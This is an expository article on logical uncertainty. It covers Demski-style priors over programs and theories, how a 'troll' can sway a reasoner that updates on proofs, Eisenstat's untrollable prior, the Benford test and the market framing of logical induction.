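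### Programs that contradict themselves

Demski leads up to his prior by considering random programs that assign truth values to numbered sentences. A program can print its answers in any order, such as "sentence 40 is true" followed by "sentence 12 is false". It may also print "sentence 40 is false" later on. Demski compares three rules for dealing with such a program:

- Keep the earliest answer for each sentence.
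- Discard the program as soon as it contradicts itself.
- Keep the latest answer for each sentence, and count the program as having no answer if it keeps changing its answer forever.

He ranks the rules by expressive power, with the earliest-answer rule lowest and the latest-answer rule highest. A program can express anything under the discard rule that it can express under the earliest-answer rule, provided it checks its own output and never answers the same question twice. Under the latest-answer rule, a program can imitate being discarded by forever alternating between "true" and "false" for every sentence.

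In this ranking, a more expressive distribution gives every outcome at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the less expressive one gives it. A reasoner using the more expressive distribution therefore needs at most a constant amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusions. Demski conjectures that each step up the ranking is a real gain. But the latest-answer rule gives a distribution that no program can approximate, so its extra power may have little use.

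The rules resemble different ways of handling contradictions between sentences. Keeping the earliest answer is like keeping the existing theory and rejecting a new sentence. Discarding the program is like discarding a whole inconsistent draw, and keeping the latest answer is like revising old beliefs. The resemblance is only partial, because Demski conjectures that his own prior is closest in power to the discard rule. A program can print everything that follows from a random theory, and if the theory is inconsistent, the program will contradict itself and be discarded. A theory can also describe what any program prints, though the description may be longer than the program. He therefore expects the two distributions to need the same amount of evidence, up to a constant multiple, to predict sequences of bits.

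None of the three rules makes a program's answers logically consistent. A program can label both A and "A implies B" true and B false without answering any question twice.

### Sampling programs instead of sentences

Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant created the modified Demski prior by adding a logical check to random programs. It starts from a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic. The sampler feeds random bits to a universal machine, which can run any program, and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the sampler adds all of it. Otherwise it discards the program and tries another.

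In this version, a consistent sentence has probability at least 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints only that sentence. A very long sentence can therefore have substantial probability if a short program can print it. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the prior can also give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

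The main reason for the change is to get useful probabilities before the reasoner finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that probabilities should do more than become coherent in the limit. A reasoner could meet that standard by assigning a theorem an arbitrary probability until it found the proof, then switching to 1. If the theorem states the result of a long computation, the reasoner might not give a useful probability until it had run the computation.

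They propose a stronger condition, inductive coherence, which applies to sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly. Quickly means that the time needed to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The condition has three parts:

- The probability of a contradiction must approach 0.
- If each sentence in such a sequence implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence at stage n must converge.
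- If exactly one of the nth sentences of three such sequences is always provably true, their probabilities at stage n must approach a sum of 1.

Suppose a program f, given a number n, prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. For every n, "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true. An inductively coherent reasoner must eventually give them probabilities that add up to no more than about 1, even when n is too large for it to run f. It must also give probabilities approaching 1 to any sequence of theorems that a program can list quickly, even if their proofs grow much too fast for the reasoner to find them in time.

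The modified prior meets the condition because a useful program needs to come up only once. Suppose a 20-bit program lists only theorems. At stage n the approximation draws 2^n random strings, so its chance of drawing this program at least once is about 63% at stage 20 and 99.97% at stage 23. The program cannot conflict with any consistent theory, so once drawn, it is rejected only if the sampler has already accepted an inconsistent program, which longer searches make increasingly unlikely. Once the program is in the theory, the reasoner accepts the theorems it prints without proving each one.

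*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a forum post that credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein, uses a similar program for the third part of the condition. For every n, the program prints the statement that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. After accepting this program, the sampler also draws short programs for the individual sentences and their negations. The check catches simple logical conflicts, so a sample can't accept two of the three sentences or reject all of them. The proof also requires a check with no dead ends, because otherwise a sample might accept neither a sentence nor its negation.

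The original prior could draw the single sentence "everything this program prints is true", which seems to do the same job, but it could also draw "something this program prints is false" first. The second sentence can be consistent with the axioms even if the program prints only theorems, because the axioms may prove each printed sentence separately without proving that all of them are true. Once the theory contains this sentence, the sampler has to reject the general statement. In the modified prior, a program might also print "something this program prints is false", but this would not block the program's actual output, since each printed theorem is still consistent with the theory. Both priors give every theorem probability 1 in the limit, but they differ in what their approximations can guarantee along the way.

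The guarantee requires a very large amount of computation. Stage n uses 2^n strings of 2^n bits each, and the method requires the exact probability over all of them. Stage 5 has 1,024 random bits, so a direct calculation would have to consider about 10^308 combinations.

### Programs that stay silent

Programs in the modified prior can skip any sentence, which led to an objection about learning. Suppose the reasoner observes a sequence of coin flips, each with a 30% chance of being true, and wants to predict the next one. A program that predicts every flip will usually make a mistake early on. Even if its predictions come from random bits with the correct 30% rate, the chance that it matches 100 flips, 30 of them true, is about 3 in 10^27.

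A program can avoid this test by making its first prediction at flip 101. The main penalty is the few extra bits needed to specify the number 101, which lower the program's probability by a factor of about 10,000. Programs of this kind therefore outweigh the ones that predicted every flip by a factor of roughly 10^22. Their predictions don't reflect the earlier flips, so the reasoner's prediction for flip 101 may be far from 30%. The original argument did not settle whether programs that predict only some of the flips could fix the prior.

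*Modified Demski Prior Problem*, a correction by the same author, keeps the objection for a reasoner who adds the observed flips as axioms but withdraws it for one who conditions on them. The author had originally been thinking of sequences that already follow from the axioms, such as the digits of π.

Silent programs also make probabilities hard to estimate. If a program hasn't yet printed a sentence, the reasoner may not be able to tell whether it ever will. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* argues that no time limit fixed in advance is therefore enough to estimate every probability to a given accuracy. The paper suggests replacing these programs with ones that read a list of sentences and must accept or reject it within a time limit. The sampler would drop any program that ran out of time or rejected both a sentence and its negation.

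This brings back the problem of dead ends. In an update to the post, the author notes that a simple rule against contradictions can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner would then become almost certain that the rule would eventually fail, however well it had worked so far. One possible remedy is to let the sampler stop there and rescale the probabilities of a sentence and its negation so that they still sum to 1.

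## The case for updating one set of beliefs on each new proof

Both kinds of sampler begin again from an empty set of sentences for every sample. Mathematicians seem to adjust the beliefs they already have instead. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence that infinitely many pairs differ by 2.

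In sequential updating, the reasoner starts with a distribution that contains no knowledge of logic and runs a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The reasoner treats each proof as an observation and conditions the distribution on it. Earlier conclusions stay in the distribution, so the reasoner never has to recompute them. The same rule covers both proofs and measurements.

Demski gives a further reason in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a forum post from May 2016 or earlier. Suppose a reasoner plans what it will do if it finds a proof of some sentence. If its beliefs after finding the proof match the conditional probabilities it had beforehand, it will still judge the plan best. Otherwise, it may want to overrule its earlier plan, or to prevent its later self from doing so.

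### Steering coin flips with true theorems

The simplest version starts from the coin-flip prior. A proof of A alone doesn't change the probability of any other sentence, because the coins are independent. The reasoner learns about other sentences only from proofs that connect them.

Suppose it proves that A implies B, where B is fresh (no earlier proof has involved it). Conditioning removes half of the cases with A true and none of those with A false, so the odds of A halve and its probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3, as in restart sampling. A proof that a fresh sentence C implies A instead removes half of the cases with A false, so the odds of A double.

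More generally, learning that A implies B multiplies the odds of A by P(B | A). This factor is 1/2 if B is fresh and close to 1 if the reasoner already expected B to be true given A.

There is no limit to the new sentences available for both kinds of proof, since A implies "A or C" and "A and C" implies A, whatever C is. Each proof of the first kind halves the odds of A and each proof of the second kind doubles them, so P(A) cannot settle anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. Ten proofs of the first kind lower P(A) from 1/2 to 1/1,025, and twenty of the second kind then raise it to 1,024/1,025. All thirty theorems are true, and a similar set exists for any other sentence. If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, whoever orders the proofs can send its probability towards 0, towards 1 or back and forth forever.

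The probabilities can also be wrong when nobody is trying to mislead the reasoner. Let n again be a number too laborious to compute, and take the ten sentences "n is divisible by 1,024", "n is divisible by 512" and so on down to "n is even". Each implies the next. Once the reasoner has proved these nine implications, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations of true and false remain possible. "n is even" is true in ten of them, so the reasoner gives it a probability of 91%. "n is divisible by 1,024" is true in one, so it gets 9%. The frequencies among whole numbers are 50% and about 0.1%. If the coins came up true 70% of the time, the same nine proofs would make the reasoner 99.99% sure that n is even.

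### The effect of one more contradiction

A commenter in the discussion of Fallenstein's formula calculated a similar shift for a reasoner that flips a coin for every sentence, including the implications. Suppose the reasoner currently gives X the probability R. A longer search then finds that X, Z and "Z implies not X" cannot all be true, where the last two have not appeared in any earlier contradiction. Both of them are true in a quarter of the draws that make X true, and the reasoner has to discard those draws. It keeps every draw that makes X false. The new probability of X is therefore

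0.75R/(1 − 0.25R).

If R was 1/2, it becomes 3/7, or about 43%. The formula leaves R unchanged only if R is 0 or 1. There are infinitely many choices of Z, so the commenter concluded that P(X) could converge only to 0 or 1, and suspected that it would not converge at all.

The reply from symmetry was that a sentence that no axiom bears on should stay near 1/2, and the arithmetic supports this. Discovering that "not X", Z and "Z implies X" also contradict one another returns the probability of X from 3/7 to exactly 1/2. The two contradictions are almost the same length, so a search in order of length will find them close together.

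A related suggestion, from a commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, is to have the theorem prover follow each proof that counts against x with one that counts against "not x". The probability of x will then fluctuate within a limited range, which may be good enough. This requires some control over the theorem prover, because someone who presents all the proofs against x first can still move its probability as far as before.

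### When the shifts cancel

Three implications connect A, B and "A or B". A implies "A or B", B implies "A or B", and if "A or B" is true and A is false, then B is true. Suppose the reasoner flips a coin for each of A, B and "A or B", and then proves the implications one at a time.

| Links proved so far | Draws with A true | Draws with A false | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| A implies "A or B" | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
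| Also B implies "A or B" | 2 | 3 | 2/5 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

If it proves the links in the reverse order, P(A) rises from 1/2 to 4/7 and then 3/5 before returning to 1/2. Once all three links are proved, each combination of A and B remains exactly once, as happens with any compound sentence whose parts are also under consideration. For such compounds, P(A) changes only because the reasoner knows some of the links before the others.

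Conditioning on a fixed, finite set of facts gives the same result in any order. Someone who wants to steer the probability of A therefore has to stop partway through, or keep introducing new compounds before the reasoner has linked up the old ones. The reasoner can block this by checking each compound's whole truth table as soon as the compound comes up.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* instead proposes averaging the effect of each fact over all the orders in which the reasoner might have learned it. In the example, the link from A to "A or B" lowers P(A) by about 13 percentage points on average, and the other two links raise it by about 5 and 8. Averaging gives each proof a fixed effect, but it doesn't determine what a reasoner who has found only one of the links should believe about A.

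### Random programs instead of coins

Coin flips also provide no way to learn from patterns. A well-known distribution that does is the Solomonoff prior, which is the distribution of the string of 0s and 1s that a universal machine outputs when it is fed random bits. Simple patterns get more weight because short programs produce them, and random bits are more likely to spell out a short program. For logic, one can read the nth digit of the output as the truth value of the nth sentence.

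This prior cannot be conditioned on logic as a whole, because the logically consistent assignments have a total probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. No program fed random bits can be guaranteed to print a consistent assignment. If one could, then feeding it only 1s would make it print a complete and consistent theory extending Peano arithmetic, which no program can do. The probability of printing such a theory by chance is also zero.

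The reasoner can still condition on finitely many proofs at a time and hope that the probabilities approach a limit, but this seems likely to have the same problem as it does with coin flips. It could also condition the prior only on the truth values that the theorem prover has settled, one digit at a time. Provable sentences would then reach probability 1 as soon as their proofs appeared. No one has proved that the reasoner would also learn every computable pattern among the sentences still open.

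Fallenstein suggested replacing the programs with machines that can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. These machines can determine whether one sentence implies another, so some of them print complete, consistent theories. Those theories have positive probability, which makes conditioning on logic straightforward. But no ordinary program can approximate the resulting probabilities, even slowly and with no known bound on the error. Demski's rule of keeping a program's latest answer has the same weakness for much the same reason.

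Garrabrant or Fallenstein (the account doesn't settle which) then proposed backup machines, which lie between ordinary programs and machines with an oracle. A backup machine prints a truth value for every sentence and may go back to change one, subject to a limit:

- Each position on the output tape has an edit mark, which starts at 0.
- The machine can change a position only if its mark is 0, and doing so sets the mark to 1.
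- Changing a position also resets the marks of all later positions to 0.

The machine can therefore change the first position once, the second twice and the third four times, with the limit doubling at each further position. Every truth value eventually settles, although an observer may not be able to tell when. These limited revisions are enough to produce a complete, consistent theory, because a machine can guess a value for each sentence and reverse a guess when it finds a contradiction. Consistent theories then have positive probability, so the reasoner can condition on logic.

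Backup machines must give every sentence a value, so they were also meant to avoid the problem of programs that give no value. A program can approximate the machines' probabilities before they are conditioned on logical consistency. The researchers left open whether it could still do so afterward, and had not spent much time on the question.

### Why checking truth tables is not enough

Checking truth tables stops someone from manipulating A's probability with compounds such as "A or C", but not with other theorems. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* includes a proof of this, due mainly to Garrabrant. The proof assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, that they respect truth tables, and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0. Someone who shows the reasoner only theorems can then push the probability of any sentence x as close to 0 or 1 as they like,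 unless it is already 0 or 1.

The proof uses the fact that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences by always answering "yes" to the former and "no" to the latter.

1. Consider the program that answers "yes" to a sentence t if P(t | x) is above 1/2, and "no" otherwise.
2. This program must make a mistake. Either it says "no" to a theorem, or it says "yes" to a refutable sentence, whose negation is then a theorem with a conditional probability below 1/2. In both cases, some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most 1/2.
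3. Show the reasoner that x implies t. This is a theorem, because t is. The odds of x are multiplied by P(t | x), so they at least halve.
4. The reasoner's new distribution satisfies the same assumptions, so repeat the process. To raise x instead, apply it to "not x".

Seven rounds are enough to lower a probability from 1/2 to below 1%. The manipulator, whom Demski calls a troll, never lies but shows the reasoner only the implication and withholds the proof of t. Demski compares this with learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and someone who hears of it may come to doubt the axiom.

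Demski hoped to avoid the problem by having the reasoner condition on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself. He required its probabilities to be coherent with GLS, a logic of provability simple enough for a program to decide what follows from what. The troll still succeeds, though only with sentences for which the reasoner leaves open the relevant questions about proof and refutation. Demski also shows how to insert extra theorems into any sequence of proofs so that the probability of some sentence keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

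The troll can also manipulate the reasoner's beliefs about sentences that have a proof or a refutation, as long as the reasoner hasn't found it yet. It can therefore make the reasoner very confident of something the reasoner will later refute, which is a problem even if beliefs about sentences that nobody can ever settle don't matter. Demski is less worried about deliberate manipulation than about the reasoner's own theorem prover happening to find proofs in a misleading order.

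In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski argues that a reasoner can't protect its beliefs from a troll by predicting the next theorem, even though an expected theorem has little effect. Suppose the axioms don't settle x, and the troll goes through all the theorems, showing that x implies each one. Each proof multiplies the odds of x by the probability of the new theorem given x and the earlier theorems shown. If the product of these probabilities stayed above some positive number, a program sampling theories from the reasoner's distribution would have a positive chance of producing a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic. That is impossible, so the product must go to 0, and so must the odds of x.

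This can happen even if the predictions keep improving. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but the product of the first n of them is 1/(n + 1). It can also happen when the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll. The reasoner is safe if it has proved each theorem before the troll presents it, but this doesn't help when the misleading order comes from the reasoner's own search.

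### Trusting later beliefs without conditioning

Demski soon doubted that a reasoner must respond to a proof by conditioning on it. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), he separates two requirements that his argument about planning had treated as one. To trust its later self, a reasoner only needs to defer to it, meaning that if it learned it would later give a sentence a probability of 70%, it would give the sentence 70% now. Conditioning also requires that its beliefs after seeing a proof equal its present conditional probabilities given that proof.

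Deferring to its later beliefs leads a reasoner to condition on proofs only if it can foresee exactly how it will react to each one. A reasoner with limited time usually can't, because its reaction may depend on long calculations it hasn't done yet. A person can trust tomorrow's calculation without knowing today what a particular lemma will contribute to it. This weakens the main argument for conditioning on proofs, since good planning may not require it. Logical inductors revise their prices without conditioning as a slow deductive process supplies theorems.

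### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If a person shows you balls from a pit, your conclusion about the colours in the pit should depend on how that person chooses the balls. Demski had not found a good way to model this for proofs, but Sam Eisenstat did, and Demski presented the result in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018.

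Eisenstat's prior is the Demski prior with a weaker consistency check, which rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the earlier ones. The new idea is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which proofs arrive. When φ arrives as the nth theorem, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence drawn is φ", a stronger statement than "φ is true".

Suppose that A and "not A" each have a 10% chance of being drawn, and that the other 80% is spread evenly over B1 to B100 and their negations, leaving a negligible share for everything else. A troll shows the reasoner that A implies B1, then that A implies B2, and so on. After ten theorems the reasoner gives A about 42%, and after all hundred about 17%. With coin flips instead, A would get about 0.1% after ten and about 8 in 10^31 after a hundred.

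The implications still count against A, because a later draw of "not B1", for example, would now rule A out. But A or "not A" could still be the next draw, so the probability of A stays between 10% and 90%. In general, the probability of an unsettled sentence stays between the chance of drawing the sentence and 1 minus the chance of drawing its negation. Garrabrant's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the reasoner conditions on the proved theorem alone. A program can also compute these probabilities to any accuracy, since truth tables are enough to check each draw.

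The probabilities also converge. Suppose that no sequence of theorems ever settles the sentence ψ, and that ψ has a 1% chance of being drawn.

1. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences, including ψ, so large that a draw falls outside it with a chance of only 0.01%.
2. Each draw is then a hundred times more likely to be ψ than to fall outside Φ. With a probability of about 99%, the sampler settles ψ before it draws anything outside Φ.
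3. There are only finitely many combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ. New theorems can rule combinations out but never bring them back, so from some point on no further combination disappears.
4. After that point, a new theorem can change the probability of ψ only through draws outside Φ, so it can make a difference of only about one percentage point. A larger Φ makes the difference as small as one likes.

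The argument requires the drawing chances to stay fixed and the theorems to be consistent with one another. The reasoner treats the theorems as if they arrived at random, but the argument works for any order, including one chosen by a troll. The limit depends only on which sentences eventually arrive. If every theorem of arithmetic does, the limit is fully coherent. But the reasoner can't tell when the last combination has disappeared, so it doesn't know how close it is to the limit.

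Comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, raise a subtler form of manipulation. The drawing chances add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. For all the others, the limits still allow probabilities to swing across most of the range between 0 and 1. An arithmetical law has infinitely many instances that seem equally important, but the prior can give only a few of them much protection against these swings. The reply was that the probabilities still converge eventually, which coin flips would not guarantee.

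The reasoner also never notices that it is being misled. Even after a troll has shown it a thousand theorems against A and none in favour, it expects the next theorem to be a random draw.

### What the safeguard costs

The sampler draws sentences with fixed chances, which protects the reasoner but also prevents it from learning much. Let G again be the law that every number has property Q. Suppose the reasoner has seen that G implies each instance and has seen proofs of Q(1) to Q(10), and that Q(11) is the only unproved instance under consideration. If the sampler is equally likely to draw G, "not G", Q(11) and "not Q(11)", the probability of Q(11) is 5/8. After a million proved instances, the probability of the next one would still be 5/8.

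Conditioning the Demski prior on the truth of the instances works better than conditioning on their positions in the sequence. The reasoner learns little from the positions, because including G hardly changes the chance that Q(1) is drawn first. Demski therefore calls the prior "dumb" in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). A reasoner who uses it does not infer hidden laws, and assumes it will eventually observe any law directly.

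This is hard to reconcile with how experts reason. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed. Eisenstat's prior limits how much such failures can count against P = NP.

### Learning which constraints hold

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted nine days after Eisenstat's result, tries to restore learning. In Eisenstat's prior, truth-table consistency is the only rule that a list of sentences must obey. The new algorithm keeps a pool of time-limited programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists by a rule of its own. It builds up a list as follows:

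1. Draw a random program. Add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far, keeps to the time limit and isn't on the blacklist.
2. Draw a random sentence φ, with φ and "not φ" equally likely.
3. Ask each program in the pool whether the list could continue with φ, and whether it could continue with "not φ". Blacklist any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Group the programs that accept only φ into one team and those that accept only "not φ" into another. Ignore the programs that accept both.
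5. Add φ or "not φ" to the list at random, in proportion to the total weight of each team, and blacklist the losing team. Then return to step 1.

A program's weight is its probability of being drawn. If the programs that accept φ have eight times the total weight of those that reject it, φ joins the list with probability 8/9. The choice is weighted because new programs keep entering the pool that fit all the past sentences but differ on the next one. A fair coin would be simpler, but it would settle half of these cases wrongly forever. When the reasoner updates on real theorems, each new theorem eliminates the programs that rejected it, while the rules that hold keep their weight. The total weight of the mistaken programs still to come should therefore shrink towards zero.

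One such rule could reject any list containing both "program t prints φ" and "not φ". A reasoner that learned this rule would trust the output of t, even for calculations too long to check. This would give it most of the benefit that the modified Demski prior gets from assigning positive probability to an infinite list of theorems. If the reasoner used a quicker check than full truth tables, it could also remain unsure about a formula with too many basic claims to work through.

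The post says these properties probably hold but doesn't prove them. It also points out some odd consequences. Because the pool grows over time, the reasoner expects the future to obey more rules than the past did. A faulty rule that rejects both φ and "not φ" only in rare cases can also stay in force for a long time and then suddenly drop out. A later note in the post says that stopping at such dead ends and rescaling still lets a program estimate the probabilities to any accuracy within a known time. The note defers the proof and describes the time bounds as very loose.

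A harder problem is that the algorithm settles almost every sentence by a known time, so it has trouble representing the belief that neither φ nor "not φ" will be proved until an astronomically long calculation has finished. A reasoner needs such beliefs to make sense of a theorem prover that works slowly through ever longer proofs.

Demski's 2020 post suggests that the difficulty is general. He imagines a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and argues that a Bayesian listener cannot meet all of these conditions:

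- It gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of sentences that a program could list.
- It is certain of whatever the speaker claims.
- Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute its probabilities.

Suppose the speaker lists theorems of Peano arithmetic. After enough of them, the listener will be more than 50% sure that the speaker will list every theorem. It trusts the speaker, so it must already give every theorem more than 50%, and every refutable sentence less than 50%. A program could then use the listener's probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

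Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a sketch of the proof. One can avoid the result by denying that any observation is perfectly reliable. He doesn't find this appealing, but admits he has no strong argument against it. The result doesn't deal with trolls directly. If it holds up, though, Eisenstat's prior cannot gain this much ability to learn while remaining both computable and Bayesian.

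### Later work

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) starts with a Bayesian update that converges by construction, then uses it to assign probabilities to first-order sentences. *Embedded Agency* (2019), however, finds that updating a prior on proofs captures mathematical intuition poorly unless one restricts the subject matter and chooses the prior carefully.

Besides using proofs, a reasoner could test a general claim on the numbers up to t and keep raising t. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a simple example in which this fails. The sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is true among the numbers up to t, for every t, but it is false of the whole numbers. A reasoner that counted each successful test as support would become more and more confident in a false sentence.

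*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) revisits the limits of computable inductive logics. A program can approximate a coherent prior over arithmetic in the limit, as Demski's algorithm was designed to do, but it cannot in general compute how large its error is at any finite step. Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem by requiring only truth-table consistency at each step. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, puts forward logical induction for beliefs that change while proofs are still arriving. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* called logical induction the "gold standard" in 2018.

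## The case for learning how often similar questions come out true

The samplers and Bayesian updaters described so far are mostly designed to become coherent in the long run. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue that this goal leaves out an essential part of the problem. Suppose someone needs a quick probability for a mathematical question, and 25% of similar questions have turned out true. The answer should be close to 25%. A proof or refutation may later move it to 1 or 0, but that doesn't help someone who has to answer now. A method that answers 90% to every such question until it finds a proof is just as coherent in the limit as one that answers 25%.

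### From one sentence to a sequence of sentences

A single question can't distinguish the good method from the bad one, since a proof or refutation eventually corrects both. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore proposes asking harder questions as the program gets more time. For example, one could allow the program n² steps on day n and ask whether the digit of π at position 10^n is 7. As far as anyone knows, n² steps soon become far too few to compute the digit, so the program has to guess. We can then ask whether the probabilities it assigns approach 10%.

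We can arrange the probabilities in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Coherence in the limit concerns only how each row behaves as the number of days goes to infinity, while the new standard concerns the diagonal, which contains the probability of sentence 1 on day 1, of sentence 2 on day 2 and so on.

A commenter on the post asked whether such a scheme gives probabilities to individual sentences or only to the infinite sequence. The program gives each sentence a number, but the standard applies only to the infinite sequence, so a program that answers 0 for the first billion days and 10% from then on still meets it.

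### The Benford test

Benford's law describes the first digits of many collections of numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1. A number begins with 1 if the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log10 2, which is about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds the same irrational number to the logarithm, which spreads the fractional parts evenly between 0 and 1.

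The Benford test uses much larger powers of 3. In arrow notation, 3↑k means 3^k, and each further arrow means repeating the operation with one arrow fewer. Then 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. Since it is a power of 3, 30.1% seems to be the only reasonable probability to assign quickly to the claim that it begins with 1.

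The nth sentence of the test is "3↑…↑3, with n arrows, begins with 1." A program passes if its probabilities for these sentences approach log10 2 while it keeps within a time limit. The limit may grow extremely fast, but the numbers in the test eventually outgrow every permitted limit, so the program cannot pass by computing the digits.

A program can pass by always answering 0.301, so the challenge is to pass with a general method that doesn't have the answer built in. The test also depends on the unproved assumption that 30.1% is the best answer. That is true only if these particular powers of 3 follow Benford's law and no quick calculation can pick out some of them for which another probability would be better.

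To state this assumption precisely, Garrabrant and colleagues define an irreducible pattern. It is an infinite set of sentences, each provable or refutable, that a program can recognise within the time limit. The pattern has probability p if the share of true sentences stays close to p in every part of it that a program can pick out. Among the first m sentences picked out by a program of K bits, the share must differ from p by less than

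cK · √(log log m) / √m,

where the constant c is the same for all programs. As m goes from ten thousand to a million, this allowance shrinks by a factor of about nine. Longer programs have a larger allowance because there are more of them, and some will pick out an unusual selection by luck. If independent coin flips with a probability p of heads decided which sentences were true, the set would meet the condition with probability 1. The sentences "n is divisible by 4" do not meet it. A quarter of them are true, but a very short program can pick out the even values of n, for which half are true.

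### A search for the right comparison

A program passes the generalised Benford test if its probabilities approach p along every irreducible pattern. It doesn't know in advance which patterns exist, so for each sentence it has to find a suitable class of settled sentences for comparison. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does this by trying out short programs. For sentence number N, it considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and works out a penalty for each candidate P:

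1. Take a short program Y that accepts sentence N. The sentences it accepts serve as a challenge to P.
2. Take another short program X that accepts sentence N. The sentences it accepts serve as a reference class in defence of P.
3. Go through the sentences that both programs accept, and stop at the first one that the algorithm cannot prove or refute in time. Let Q be the number of sentences settled by then, and F the share of them that are true.
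4. Compare the length of X in bits with |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)), where K(Y) is the length of Y. The larger number is the penalty for this pair of programs.
5. For each Y, keep the penalty from the X that makes it smallest. The penalty for P is the largest of these.

The algorithm reports the P with the smallest penalty, which depends on two numbers. One is the length of X, which is included to favour simple reference classes. The other grows when the settled sentences disagree with P, and the same disagreement increases it more when there are more settled sentences.

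To see why this works, suppose sentence N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be a program that recognises the pattern. If P is the candidate closest to p, Z can serve as the defence against every challenge. The penalty then stays below some fixed number C, by the definition of an irreducible pattern.

If P is wrong by a fixed amount, Z can serve as the challenge. Any defence longer than C bits incurs a penalty above C from its length alone. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and each one still eligible as a defence shares infinitely many sentences with Z. A fraction p of those shared sentences are true, and as the algorithm settles more of them, the penalty for disagreeing with them rises past C. The reported probability must therefore approach p.

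This can take a long time. Suppose Z has 12 bits and the true frequency is 30.1%. When Z is used to challenge P = 1/2, the penalty rises above 12 only after the algorithm has settled more than a million sentences in the pattern. Real computers can settle the first two sentences in the Benford test (27 begins with 2, and 3^27 begins with 7) but not the third.

The algorithm is also not designed to become coherent in the limit, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as its main drawback. Their theorem does not constrain the probabilities of sentences that belong to no irreducible pattern, or of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

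### Relations between sentences

The modified Demski prior meets a condition called inductive coherence, which covers the logical relations that the Benford algorithm ignores. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductively coherent reasoner learns to give nearly the same probability to provably equivalent sentences, even if the proofs of equivalence are far too long for it to find. The reasoner is also coherent in the limit, because a program can list the same sentence over and over, which makes the condition apply to each sentence by itself.

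But inductive coherence doesn't require a reasoner to learn frequencies. Exactly one of the sentences "the first digit is 1" to "the first digit is 9" is true of any number, so the sum of their probabilities must approach 1. Giving each a probability of 1/9 would satisfy this as well as following Benford's law would.

Logical induction combines the two kinds of learning, and derives both from a single condition about betting.

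### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, a deductive process adds a finite number of theorems to a public list. By day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner posts a price for a share in every sentence. A share is worth a dollar if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at its posted prices.

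A trader is a program that writes a new trading strategy every day. The strategy turns the prices so far into orders, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". If A costs 40 cents and B 30 cents, this order costs 60 cents. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can work without using what the sentences mean. For example, one simple strategy compares the prices of A and "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

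Judging a trader means working out what its holdings would be worth under every assignment of truth values consistent with truth tables and the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit over time. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 by then. Every share it owns or buys later earns 50 cents, so its winnings have no limit.

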